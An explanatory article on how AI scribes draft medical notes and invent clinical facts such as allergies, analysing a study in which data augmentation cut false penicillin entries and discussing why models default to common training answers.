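# Invented clinical facts in AI-drafted medical notes, and how data augmentation changes the error rate

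## How an AI-drafted medical note is made, and what counts as an invented fact

An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the medical note with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Doctors have had software to help with documentation for about two decades, much of it for transcription. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) links the recent surge of interest to large language models, which can turn an ordinary conversation into a finished-looking note. The share of Australian general practitioners who use a scribe rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025, according to *Off the Record*, a discussion paper by Digital Rights Watch (2026).

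The drafts read fluently, but some contain facts that nobody mentioned. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial products and found that two had described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Researchers call a statement that the conversation does not support a hallucination, or more plainly, an invented fact. Deciding whether a line is invented takes care, and it helps to know how the line was produced.

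### From the recording to the signature

A phone, tablet or desktop computer in the consulting room captures the sound. A speech recogniser, which is a neural network separate from the language model, converts the audio into a transcript of what the doctor and patient said. It predicts the most probable next word from the sound and the words it has already transcribed, so the transcript is a guess, though usually a good one. The language model then uses the transcript and the vendor's instructions to write the note, also by choosing probable next words. Digital Rights Watch thinks it most likely that vendors build on general-purpose models, because making one from scratch would cost so much.

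Unlike a faithful transcript, a good note leaves out much of what was said. Deciding what is relevant and what can safely be dropped takes judgement, according to *For the record*, a narrative review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare. The model also usually has less information than the doctor. It cannot see the room, so a doctor who wants the examination in the note must say the findings aloud. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), calls this "a little weird" in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Some hospitals connect the scribe to the patient's record, which can supply details such as the name and the date of the visit, but otherwise the model has little more than the conversation.

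The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs. In Australia, the clinician who signs is legally responsible for the note, and general practitioners told Digital Rights Watch that their insurers will not cover malpractice arising from an AI scribe's errors. It is harder to establish how much clinicians read before signing. About 70% of UCSF's physicians use a scribe, and Medical Economics reports that the hospital has no technical means of confirming that a physician has read a note before signing it. Wachter doubts that anyone who has just reviewed 49 perfect notes gives full attention to the fiftieth. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy institute, reports that Ontario's auditor general has recommended that clinicians confirm their review before an AI-generated note enters the record. This would leave a record of the confirmation, but a hurried doctor could tick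 the box without reading the note.

### A form with fixed fields

One of the most common layouts is the SOAP note, named for its four parts. Subjective holds what the patient reports, and Objective holds what the clinician measures or observes. Assessment is the clinician's view of what is wrong, and Plan is what happens next. The template in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows the usual contents. Symptoms, past illnesses, smoking, alcohol and current medicines go under Subjective. Blood pressure, examination findings and test results go under Objective. The Assessment contains a numbered list of problems and gives each one a status, which can be "unknown".

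Many notes divide these parts further. *Improving Clinical Note Generation from Complex Doctor-Patient Conversation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses fifteen fields, including Allergies, Medication, Family History, Social History and Immunization History. These fields let a busy reader find a patient's allergies without reading the whole page, but they also create a difficulty for the person or AI system filling them in. A free-prose summary can leave out a topic that never came up, but a form with an "Allergies" field includes it even if nobody mentioned allergies, so the writer has to either enter something or leave it blank.

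### One conversation and four possible entries

Suppose a 40-year-old man sees his doctor about a sore throat. He says he has had it since Sunday, had a bit of a fever the first night and is taking only paracetamol. The doctor looks at his throat, tells him it is probably a virus and asks him to come back on Friday if it is no better. Neither of them mentions allergies.

The scribe's draft might list "penicillin" in the allergy field though nothing in the conversation supports it. The entry would be unsupported even if the man turned out to have the allergy, because the model had no source for it. A reader could not tell from the note alone whether the entry was correct.

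If nobody asked the patient about allergies, "no known allergies" is as much an invented fact as "penicillin" is. A doctor who later reads the entry while considering an antibiotic will assume that somebody asked and the patient said no. That exchange never took place, even though many patients would have given the same answer and the phrase is strictly true when no allergy is known.

If allergies did not come up during the visit, a note that reads "Not discussed" is accurate. A blank field also invents nothing, but its meaning depends on the reader's conventions. According to the documentation for Oracle's health-record software, "No Known Allergies" has a predefined code, and the absence of any information means "Not Asked". A reader who knows that rule can interpret an empty field in that software, but an empty field in an AI-drafted note might also mean that the patient named an allergy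 and the model left it out.

The same four entries fare quite differently if the conversation changes by one exchange.

| Entry in the allergy field | Allergies never come up | Doctor asks, patient says he has none | Patient reports a penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Penicillin" | Invented | Contradicts the patient | Supported |
| "No known allergies" | Invented | Supported | Contradicts the patient |
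| "Not discussed" | Accurate | Wrong, and loses his answer | Wrong, and loses the allergy |
| Blank | Asserts nothing, but ambiguous | Omission | Omission |

So a fact can be present, denied or unmentioned, and a denial gives information that silence does not. Standards for health records distinguish the two. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, has separate codes for "No known allergies" and "No information about allergies" in its *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, and it makes the same distinction for medications, health problems, immunisations and past procedures. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells clinicians to record drug allergy status as "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain", and to confirm it with the patient before prescribing any drug. None of these three fits the sore-throat conversation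 perfectly, since "unable to ascertain" suggests that somebody tried. "Unable to ascertain" does fit a consultation about chest pain in the audit by Fox and colleagues, where the doctor asked about allergies but the recording of the answer was inaudible. The scribe's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

Denials make up a large share of what a scribe has to process, because doctors run through lists of symptoms and patients keep saying no. In the conversations that Li and colleagues collected, GPT-4 labelled 24,687 mentions of symptoms as absent and 12,034 as present. It labelled another 1,270 as "unknown", meaning that the symptom came up but its status remained uncertain, perhaps until a test. A symptom that nobody raised gets no label. The labels cover only symptoms and diseases, so they don't directly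 help with the allergy field discussed here.

### Omissions, mishearings and reasonable inferences

An omission is something relevant that the doctor or patient said but the note leaves out. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a prescription and no allergy status. Reducing invented facts can increase omissions, and vice versa. For example, a model that always left the allergy field blank would never invent an allergy, but it would omit every real one.

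Mishearings begin earlier, in the speech recogniser. Fox and colleagues found a note in which Cetraben, a skin moisturiser the doctor had prescribed, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Nobody outside the company can see which component went wrong, but a mishearing is the likely explanation because the names sound alike and the product worked from audio. If the transcript contains the wrong word, a note that follows it faithfully is still false, and a checker who compares the two will not find the error. Finding it requires the recording or someone who was in the room. Retraining the language model on better notes would not stop the recogniser from mishearing words.

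The cause of a wrong entry is not always clear. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded "nil known" under allergies for a patient who had said they were allergic to prawns. The speech recogniser may have missed the word, or the language model may have failed to use it. Either way, the entry contradicts what the patient said, which is a different error from adding a detail that the conversation never covered.

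Inferences are hard to judge because doctors do not say everything they conclude, and a note confined to spoken words would often lack a diagnosis. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the scribe vendor Augnito, sorts the statements in a note into five tiers: direct statement, paraphrase, inference, overreach and contradiction. It accepts the first three. If a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, "likely peptic ulcer disease" passes as a conclusion that a trained clinician would draw. Overreach is information with no basis for inference. The paper's example is a note that lists a family history of diabetes after the patient reported no family history, which looks more like a contradiction. A clearer example would be an allergy entry when allergies never came up in the conversation.

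Vachhani and colleagues make a serious case for allowing inference. If developers penalised a scribe for every unspoken conclusion, its notes might match the transcript but leave out the clinical reasoning. They also accept stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" when the patient's vital signs are normal. This does not justify adding "no known allergies" as another stock phrase, because normal vital signs are evidence about distress, while a sore throat since Sunday is no evidence about allergies either way. Checking whether anything in the conversation bears on a statement is enough to judge most allergy entries but fewer diagnoses, and measured error rates vary a good deal with how strictly the assessor applies this test.

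### How a model learns to write notes

A language model is first trained on a large amount of general text. Fine-tuning trains it further on examples of one task. For medical notes, each example pairs a transcript with a reference note, the human-written note that the model should imitate. Fine-tuning gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words of the reference note become more probable given the transcript.

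Li and colleagues made 1,200 such pairs. Medical students, residents and doctors acted out consultations, and whoever played the doctor wrote the note afterwards. A speech recogniser produced the transcripts, and people corrected them by hand until only about one word in a hundred was wrong. Because so few transcription errors remain, a wrong allergy in a draft most probably comes from the model that wrote it.

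Reference notes are also used to check drafts, which can change the definition of an invented fact without readers noticing. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check each sentence of a draft against the transcript. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. The two methods can give different results. If the doctor in the sore-throat consultation knew of a penicillin allergy from the man's old records and typed it into the reference note, a model that wrote "penicillin" would match the note but state a fact that nobody had spoken. Fine-tuning on that transcript and note would reward the model for doing so.

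A prompt is the written instruction that accompanies the transcript when the model drafts a note. A vendor can change it in minutes without changing the model's internal numbers. The prompts that Asgari and colleagues tried instructed the model to return "NOT MENTIONED" where the transcript had nothing to report. One of their style rules also read "Always document if drug allergies are present or not". Taken literally, that rule allows only two answers, and either would be invented if allergies never came up in the conversation.

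Training frequency, which is how often an answer appears in the notes a model was trained on, is easy to confuse with base rate, which is how often a fact is true in a stated group of people. If 700 of 1,000 training notes list a penicillin allergy, and 50 of the 500 patients at a clinic have one, the training frequency is 70% and the clinic's base rate is 10%. A model that gives the most common training answer whenever a conversation doesn't mention allergies will write "penicillin" far too often for that clinic. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one fine-tuned model, which tended to write "penicillin" when nobody had mentioned an allergy.

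Data augmentation means adding altered or synthetic examples to the training data. A researcher might take a conversation about a penicillin allergy, change the allergy to latex in both the transcript and the note, and train on the new version as well. This makes penicillin a smaller share of the allergies in the training data, but it doesn't show the model what to write when nobody mentions allergies. For that, the researcher could delete the exchange about allergies from the transcript and put "not discussed" in the note's allergy field.

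Outsiders can seldom find out which models run the products that clinics buy, or what data those models were trained on. None of the Australian-based vendors that Digital Rights Watch reviewed discloses its underlying model. The group sent seven companies questions, including which models they used, and two replied. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they tested, so they identify them by date. A University of Edinburgh review, summarised by Medical Economics, found that many scribes run on proprietary models from large American companies, with training data that outsiders cannot inspect. A hospital choosing between scribes therefore cannot count how many of the training notes behind each one list penicillin.

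## The penicillin experiment: one model before and after data augmentation

Li and colleagues had produced their training notes themselves, so they could count how often the notes listed penicillin as an allergy. It appeared far too often, so they rewrote the allergies in the training conversations and trained the model on the altered data. The share of test notes in which the model listed a penicillin allergy fell from 31.5% to 20%, compared with a true share of 19.5% in the test conversations.

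The percentages are totals over 200 notes, and a total can be right even if many of the individual notes are wrong. The drop therefore may not be the nearly complete fix it appears to be. The paper also leaves some basic facts about its data unclear, which makes the drop harder to interpret.

### Made-up patients

The researchers' dataset, CliniKnote, contains 1,200 acted consultations. They used 1,000 to train models and 200 to test them. They followed the method of Fareez, Parikh and colleagues (2022), whose paper *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews* describes recorded interviews focused on respiratory complaints. Those interviews follow the format of a clinical skills exam, in which a medical student questions somebody playing a patient. Two researchers worked on both datasets.

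CliniKnote contains no real patient's information. This avoids the privacy problems of recording real consultations, but people had to invent every patient, and they repeated details. The August 2024 version of the paper prints the social history of two patients, and both are retired librarians. The allergies seem repetitive too. Li and colleagues put penicillin at 82.6% "among the whole dataset", probably because it is the first drug allergy that comes to a medical student's mind.

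One of the librarians, Mr MacLean, has a burning sensation when he urinates. The doctor asks about allergies and he answers "Just penicillin", which the note records in its allergy field. His note also shows how the dataset handles information missing from the conversation. The doctor never asks about past operations, and the note has "Not taken" under Past Surgical History, as it does for his temperature and oxygen level.

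Elsewhere, the same reference note contains invented facts. It records that Mr MacLean has no blurred or double vision, though nobody in the conversation asks about his sight. It also says he denies hearing loss, tinnitus, nausea and vomiting, none of which came up. One published example can't show how often this happens across 1,200 notes. But a model trained on notes like this one would learn from examples in which a topic nobody mentioned is recorded as "Not taken" in one field and as a denial in another.

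### How the researchers replaced the allergies

The paper's June 2025 revision describes the augmentation. For each conversation, Li and colleagues randomly draw between zero and four allergies from a list of 30 common ones. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then rewrites the dialogue so that the patient reports those allergies. A string comparison of the old and new texts confirms that GPT-4 changed nothing else.

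That last check is sensible, because a language model that has to change one answer may change others too. But it would cause trouble in Mr MacLean's consultation. Suppose the draw gives him kiwi and walnuts. His answer about allergies changes, but near the end the doctor still promises an antibiotic "safe for someone with a penicillin allergy". If GPT-4 alters that sentence too, a strict comparison should reject the rewrite. If it leaves the sentence alone, the conversation mentions a penicillin allergy while the new allergy field lists only kiwi and walnuts. Training on that pair would teach a model to ignore a spoken mention of penicillin. This matters because doctors who prescribe antibiotics often return to the allergy later in the conversation.

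The draw changes the mix of allergies. If it gives zero, one, two, three or four allergies equally often, a conversation gets two on average. One conversation in five has none, and each of the 30 allergies on the list appears in 2/30 of the conversations, or about 6.7%. Penicillin therefore appears in about 6.7% of the rewritten conversations if it is on the list, and in none if it isn't. Its frequency in training also depends on how many of the original conversations are kept. Taking 82.6% as penicillin's share of the original conversations, a training set with equal numbers of original and rewritten conversations would still have penicillin in roughly 41% to 45% of them.

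It is unclear whether the list of 30 includes penicillin. Li and colleagues credit the list to the Food Standards Agency, the food safety regulator for most of the UK. The agency's *Food allergen labelling and information requirements technical guidance* refers to 14 major allergens that food businesses must declare. Norwich City Council's *Advice on food allergens* names all 14, and none is a drug. The list of 30 must also have drawn on something else, and a food regulator is an unlikely source for penicillin.

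The 2024 version of the paper suggests otherwise. It includes a prompt for replacing allergies that lists 75 possible replacements. Sixty-six are foods or food additives, including tapioca and agar agar, and nine are drugs. The drugs include penicillin and amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. A count of notes containing the word "penicillin" would miss a patient with an amoxicillin allergy. The prompt may come from an earlier round of the work, since it also differs from the 2025 description in other ways. It asks GPT-4 to pick the replacements, and a language model choosing at random may not pick each option equally often.

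The 2024 prompt also requires "one or more random allergens", so no patient can end up without an allergy. It instructs GPT-4 to return the conversation unchanged if the doctor never asks about allergies. Augmentation with this prompt would have made penicillin less common among patients with allergies, but it would not have added any conversations in which allergies go unmentioned.

A draw of zero allergies, as in the 2025 description, adds patients without allergies, but it is uncertain how the researchers changed the dialogue for them. GPT-4 could have had the patient answer "No, none", or it could have deleted the doctor's question as well. Only a deleted question, paired with "Not taken" in the allergy field, would show the model what to write when allergies aren't discussed, which is when Li and colleagues say the errors arose. The denial seems likelier, because the 2024 prompt includes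 an instruction to change the patient's answer but doesn't mention the doctor's question.

### What the model wrote

The penicillin figures come from qCammel-13b, an open medical language model with 13 billion parameters (internal numbers), which is small by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters for a particular task. For the penicillin figures, they used fifteen adapters, one for each section of the note, and trained each one on two passes through the data.

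One adapter therefore wrote only allergy fields and learned only from allergy fields. If the answers in those fields are lopsided, the adapter has little to learn besides that imbalance. A model that writes the whole note at once might learn the same imbalance just as strongly, or more weakly. The researchers also trained qCammel-13b to write whole notes and tested other models, including GPT-4o, but they report penicillin rates only for the fifteen-adapter version.

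Those rates are more informative than the paper's main scores, most of which compare a draft with the reference note. ROUGE, for example, counts overlapping words. Mr MacLean's allergy field reads "Penicillin: Causes unspecified allergic reaction". A draft with "Latex" in place of "Penicillin" would match four of those five words, but it would be dangerous if someone relied on it to choose an antibiotic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the available metrics don't capture crucial errors well, and in 2024 they wrote that evaluation by human experts had yet to be done.

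The reported drop of 11.5% is in percentage points, or a little over a third of the original rate. In a test set of 200, the rates correspond to 63 notes that mentioned penicillin before augmentation and 40 after it, while 39 patients had the allergy.

At least 24 of the 63 penicillin entries were therefore wrong, even if the model found all 39 patients with the allergy. That is 38% of its penicillin entries, and 15% of the 161 conversations where the patient had no penicillin allergy. After augmentation, the same calculation gives a minimum of one wrong entry.

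Li and colleagues add that the model "tends to output penicillin when no allergy is mentioned in the dialogue", but they don't report how many times this happened. "No allergy is mentioned" could mean that nobody raised the subject, or that the doctor asked and the patient said no. In the second case, the model must have either missed the patient's answer or overridden it. The next section discusses why the model would give the most common answer when the dialogue mentions no allergy.

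The number of conversations that never mention allergies is also missing, and a clinic would need it to judge its own risk. Suppose exactly 24 entries were wrong and all of them came from these conversations. If the test set had 40 such conversations, the model invented a penicillin allergy in 60% of them; if it had 120, the rate was 20%. A clinic would see few of these errors in either case if its doctors nearly always ask about allergies, but it could see many if they seldom ask.

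### How a correct total can hide wrong notes

The minimum of one wrong entry after augmentation assumes that the model found every patient with a penicillin allergy. If it missed some, it must have listed penicillin for other patients to reach 40. In any set of notes,

wrong penicillin entries − missed penicillin allergies = penicillin entries − patients with the allergy.

After augmentation the right-hand side is 40 − 39 = 1. The model could have made one false entry and missed no patients. It could also have made 30 correct entries and 10 false ones and missed 9 patients, which also gives 40 entries for 39 patients. In that case a quarter of its penicillin entries would be false, and nearly a quarter of the patients with the allergy would have a note that doesn't mention it.

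A program that did not use the conversations could do just as well on the total. If it added "penicillin" to 40 notes at random, about eight of the entries would be correct by chance.

| Possible outcome in 200 notes | Right entries | Wrong entries | Missed allergies | Notes listing penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before augmentation, no allergies missed | 39 | 24 | 0 | 63 |
| Before augmentation, nine missed | 30 | 33 | 9 | 63 |
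| After augmentation, no allergies missed | 39 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| After augmentation, nine missed | 30 | 10 | 9 | 40 |
| Forty notes chosen blindly | 8 | 32 | 31 | 40 |

The outcomes in which qCammel-13b missed few allergies are by far the most likely. Finding "Just penicillin" in a transcript is easy for a language model, and the paper includes a case in which this one correctly recorded a latex allergy. But this judgement rests on what such models can usually do, because the published totals fit every row marked "after augmentation" and also the row for a model working blindly.

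Counting only penicillin also misses any other allergies the model might have invented. With the draw described in 2025, four in five rewritten conversations contain at least one allergy. A model trained on them could learn that patients usually have an allergy, and keep inventing allergies when a conversation doesn't mention any, but with a wider choice of names. If all 23 penicillin entries that disappeared from the total had been replaced by other invented allergies, spread over the other 29 or 30 names on the list, each name would appear less than once on average, and the penicillin rate would be the same as it is now.

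The model may have replaced the false penicillin allergy with another false allergy, such as one to peanuts. That might do patients less harm, because a false peanut allergy won't stop a doctor from prescribing amoxicillin, but the notes would be no more accurate. Li and colleagues don't report how often the model named any allergy in conversations where the patient had none, so their results don't rule this out.

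### Whether chance could explain the drop

The test used only 200 conversations, so both rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 38% before augmentation and about 15% to 26% after it. If we treat the two sets of notes as coming from unrelated conversations, the estimated drop is 11.5 points, with an interval from 3 to 20. The rate very probably fell, but it is much less certain whether it fell slightly or by more than half.

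Both versions of the model presumably wrote notes for the same 200 conversations, so they should be compared note by note. The usual method, McNemar's test, compares the number of notes that lost a penicillin entry after augmentation with the number that gained one, excluding conversations where the two versions agree. Li and colleagues publish only the totals, 63 notes with an entry before augmentation and 40 after. These show that 23 more notes lost an entry than gained one, but not how many did each.

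The totals still limit how likely it is that the drop arose by chance. If 23 notes lost the entry and none gained it, a split that lopsided would occur about once in four million tries, assuming losses and gains were equally likely. If all 63 original entries disappeared and penicillin turned up in 40 different notes, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The true counts lie between these extremes, almost certainly nearer the first, because both versions should have recognised many of the same real allergies. The exact probability can't be calculated without the missing counts, but luck in the choice of test conversations is a poor explanation for the drop.

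The close match between 20% and 19.5% is a weaker result. If the model had invented 10 entries and missed 9, a fresh set of 200 conversations could easily produce an excess of nine penicillin entries or a shortfall of seven. These calculations also leave out chance variation in training. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give somewhat different models if the examples are in a different order. The paper gives one figure before augmentation and one after, so it doesn't show how much the rate would vary between training runs.

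### Two percentages that do not fit together

Penicillin accounts for 82.6% of the whole dataset and 19.5% of the test set, but it is unclear what the first percentage measures. If both are shares of conversations, they are very hard to reconcile. About 991 of the 1,200 patients would have a penicillin allergy, with only 39 of them in the test set and the other 952 among the 1,000 training conversations. A randomly selected test set of 200 should have contained about 165 patients with the allergy.

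The 82.6% may instead be penicillin's share of the allergies that patients name. If each patient with an allergy names one, the 39 patients with a penicillin allergy would be 82.6% of about 47 patients with any allergy. The other 153 would have either said they had none or never discussed allergies. This is the simplest way to make the numbers agree, since it doesn't require a strange split or a change to the test conversations.

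But it complicates the explanation of the error. Penicillin would then appear in only about one in five of the original training notes, and most allergy fields would contain something like "none" or "Not taken". A model that filled every gap with the most common entry would write one of those. Penicillin would be the most common entry only among those that name an allergy, so something else must have led the model to name one.

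Another possibility is that Li and colleagues augmented the test conversations. If they had rewritten all 200 using a list of 30 that included penicillin, about 13 patients would have the allergy. To reach 39 from a starting rate of 82.6%, they would have had to leave about 34 conversations unchanged. The latex allergy that the model recorded correctly is weak evidence against a complete rewrite, because it also appears in the human-written reference note and latex is not among the 75 replacements in the 2024 prompt. If that example comes from the test set, as seems likely, at least one test conversation probably kept its original allergy.

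If the test set had the same artificial mix of allergies as the new training data, the model could get close to the right total just by learning the new frequencies. An untouched test set is harder and more useful because its mix of allergies differs from the one in the training data. But the test patients are also made up, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would match a real clinic's base rate.

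### Keywords that made the allergy field worse

Li and colleagues also tried to improve the notes by giving the model a list of keywords along with the conversation. Their note format starts with such a list, divided into what is present, past, in the family, absent or unknown. According to the 2025 revision, the keywords improved the more complex sections of the note but made the allergy section worse.

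A list of keywords could plausibly help with a long account of how an illness developed, which has many details to track. An allergy field usually depends on one question and one short answer, so the keywords add little there, and they bring their own mistakes. The best keyword extractor in the 2024 version, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, found 78% of the keywords it should have, and about 27% of those it produced were wrong. The published list for Mr MacLean puts "diabetes" under family, although the diabetes is his own and he mentions none in his parents. A model that followed the list would record a family history that he never reported.

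Keywords also don't help when a topic never comes up in the conversation. If nobody mentions allergies, the keyword list contains no allergy, and the model is missing the same information as it was without keywords.

### No released data and no replication

The June 2025 revision keeps the penicillin result but doesn't settle the questions about it. It links to a demonstration page but not to the 1,200 conversations. The dataset doesn't appear to be public, and nobody seems to have published a replication with this model or a newer one.

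A table with one row for each of the 200 test conversations would answer most of the open questions. Each row would show whether the patient reported a penicillin allergy, reported something else, denied having allergies or was never asked, and what the model wrote before and after augmentation. Readers could then count the invented and missed allergies, run the paired test and see whether the penicillin entries that disappeared became "none", "Not taken" or "walnuts".

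## Theory: why a model writes the commonest answer when nothing was said

Li and colleagues noticed that their model tended to write "penicillin" when no allergy was mentioned. This fits the idea that when a conversation contains no relevant information, the best guess is the most frequent entry in the training notes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses this idea mathematically and can be used to predict which changes to the training data should help.

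### Training odds and evidence

Take two possible allergy entries, "penicillin" and "latex". A model that fits its training data well will write them in roughly these odds:

odds in the new note = odds in the training notes × strength of the evidence in the conversation.

The strength of the evidence is also a ratio, the probability of the conversation's words when the note lists penicillin divided by their probability when it lists latex.

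Suppose the training notes list penicillin allergies 20 times as often as latex allergies, so the odds of penicillin to latex start at 20:1. A patient then says "I'm allergic to latex". Patients almost never say this when the note lists penicillin, so assume the statement is 1,000 times as likely when the note lists latex. The odds become 20:1000, or 1:50, and the model writes "latex" about 98% of the time. If nobody mentions allergies, the conversation fits both entries equally well and the odds stay at 20:1. Of the notes that list one of the two, about 95% will then list penicillin.

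If a poor recording leaves the patient's answer half audible, the evidence is weak and might favour latex over penicillin by only 10:1. The model would then still favour penicillin by 2:1, although the patient said "latex".

Training pushes a language model towards the same result as this multiplication, although the model doesn't carry it out. This happens because the model makes smaller prediction errors when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A small model that has seen its training notes only twice may match these frequencies loosely.

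Replacing penicillin with other allergies in the training data changes only how often each allergy appears, so the model still chooses between invented allergies when nobody mentions any. To avoid this, it needs to have learned "not discussed" as a possible answer. Whether it then writes "penicillin" or "not discussed" depends on which entry appears in more of the notes for training conversations where allergies never come up.

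Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a similar result for general-purpose models. If the prompt favors neither the correct answer nor a more common "shortcut" answer, the odds between them depend on how often each association appeared in the training text. To test this, they gave models a description that fitted two scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked who was being described. Across eight model configurations and 2,925 questions, between 2.5% and 37% of the answers were wrong. Many of the errors concerned facts that the same model stated correctly when asked separately.

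The assumption fits that quiz poorly, because the prompt contains a fact that should settle the answer. It fits an allergy field better when nobody has mentioned allergies, since nothing in the conversation favours penicillin over latex. But Hu and colleagues didn't test medical notes, and nobody appears to have compared the odds in a scribe's training notes with what it writes.

### What the training notes teach

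A model can learn the error from notes that are all correct. In an exam-style interview the doctor nearly always asks about allergies, so a dataset of such interviews may contain very few conversations that never mention them. For those conversations, the model has to extrapolate from ones that contain an answer. Li and colleagues, whose simulations covered only a few allergies, warned of a broader problem in which a model trained on them might produce the same allergy regardless of what the patient said.

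Notes that include facts from outside the conversation teach the model this error more directly. If a doctor copies a penicillin allergy from the patient's record into the note without mentioning it aloud, fine-tuning rewards the model for writing something that wasn't in the conversation.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, describe this problem in the summaries that hospital doctors write for patients going home. Their dataset pairs each summary with one section of the hospital notes. Some facts in the summaries are missing from that section because the doctor never documented them, documented them elsewhere, or changed something just before discharge. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that these additions usually aren't mistakes, since the doctor had a source. Radiology reports raise the same problem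 because they compare a scan with earlier images, which many datasets leave out.

A model can learn from such pairs how often doctors add an allergy, but not which patients have one. When Hegselmann and colleagues removed unsupported facts from the training summaries, the models invented fewer facts, which is good evidence that unsupported training facts cause invention in medical text. Their models worked from written hospital notes, however, so extending the result to notes drafted from conversations is an inference.

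Some of the additions are conventional. *Beyond Literal Summarization* defends stock phrases for normal findings, but in a reference note they have the same effect, because they pair a definite statement with a topic nobody mentioned. The denials in Mr MacLean's note of symptoms nobody asked about also have this effect.

Outside facts might also explain why the model in the penicillin experiment favoured "penicillin" although perhaps only one training note in five listed it and most of the others had an entry like "none". The training odds of "penicillin" to "none" would then be about 1:4. For "penicillin" to become the likelier entry when allergies never came up, the share of penicillin notes based on such conversations would have to be more than four times the share of "none" notes based on them. That could happen if the people playing doctors wrote "none" only after hearing a denial, but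 sometimes added a penicillin allergy from the patient's invented history without asking about it. This is a guess that can't be checked without the 1,200 conversations.

### The pull of the form

If every training note has an entry in its allergy field, the model learns that a blank is very improbable, whatever the conversation contains. If the notes never use "not discussed", the model learns that this is very improbable too. It therefore learns to write one of the familiar entries, though the conversation can influence which one.

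Chen and Hirschberg (2024), in *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization*, tested this on medical notes. They gave 200 short conversations, most covering a single topic, to LED, a model that another team had fine-tuned on long consultations with complete SOAP notes. The long consultations averaged more than 1,800 tokens (words or parts of words) and the short ones about 144. LED's notes were much longer than the human-written ones and included medical terms absent from the conversations, especially in the Objective section. Chen and Hirschberg concluded that when LED lacked information, it produced text resembling its training notes.

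They also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instructing them to leave out anything not explicitly mentioned and to write "N/A" in a section with no information. These models added far fewer unsupported terms, although they still added their own suggestions to the assessment and plan. It's unclear from this comparison how much the "N/A" instruction helped, because the GPT models were also much larger and had not been fine-tuned on complete notes. The measure is also crude, because it counts "influenza" as unsupported if the speakers said "flu". Even the human-written notes contain unsupported terms by that standard.

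Chen and Hirschberg asked for known allergies, family history and several other items in their prompt for LED. They removed that list from the GPT prompts because the GPT models would otherwise point out that some of the information was not part of the conversation. If allergies were not discussed, that remark would be the accurate entry for the allergy field.

A prompt can easily give a model an acceptable way to report missing information. The prompt in *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a study of SOAP notes, tells the model to write "No information provided" in any section the dialogue doesn't support. Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that the available answers matter. In *CalBrief* (2026), which tests how models judge scientific evidence, three strong models became much more cautious when "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" were added to the permitted labels, with no other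 change. Every reference answer in the benchmark is one of two definite labels, so it can't show whether the extra caution was justified.

A note can be divided into sections without encouraging invention. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a note-writing system that searches the conversation with a separate query for each SOAP section. Its developers think this probably kept the notes closer to what the speakers said. A field may help if it directs the model to the right part of the conversation, but it may do harm if it requires an answer the conversation doesn't contain.

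### What negative examples change

A negative example pairs a conversation that leaves out a fact with a note that does not assert it. For example, the conversation never mentions allergies, and the note lists allergies as "not discussed".

Suppose a training set contains 100 conversations in which nobody mentions allergies. The notes for 60 say "penicillin", 30 say "no known allergies" and 10 name something else. A researcher keeps these conversations and their notes unchanged and adds new negative examples. If the model learns the resulting proportions perfectly, its probabilities for the next such conversation are as follows.

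| Negative examples added | "Penicillin" | "No known allergies" | Other allergy | "Not discussed" | Likeliest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | "Penicillin" |
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 7% | 33% | "Penicillin" |
| 61 | 37% | 19% | 6% | 38% | "Not discussed" |
| 100 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50% | "Not discussed" |

The effect on the notes depends on how the model picks words from its probabilities. A model that samples writes each entry in proportion to its probability, so it improves gradually as negative examples are added. It writes "penicillin" in 40% of these notes with 50 negative examples and in 30% with 100.

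By contrast, a model that always picks the most likely entry writes "penicillin" in every one of these notes at the start, and still does so after 50 additions. At 60 the two entries are equally likely, and from 61 on the model writes "not discussed" every time. A researcher who stopped at 50 would conclude that negative examples don't work, while one who tried 100 would conclude that they eliminate the error. Developers can also choose settings between these extremes, which make the change steep but less abrupt.

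Sampling would be a simpler explanation for why the model wrote "penicillin" when "none" was the more common entry. At training odds of one "penicillin" to four "none", a sampling model would write "penicillin" in a fifth of the notes for conversations that never mention allergies. Li and colleagues' original model made at least 24 false penicillin entries. That would take about 120 such conversations among the 161 test patients without the allergy, which seems like a lot for exam-style interviews.

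When a model samples its answers, adding training examples brings diminishing returns. To get "penicillin" down to 5% of these notes, the researcher would need 1,100 negative examples, because the original 60 bad notes remain in the training data. Correcting those notes is far more efficient, since changing 50 of the 60 to "not discussed" would cut penicillin's share to 10% without adding any conversations.

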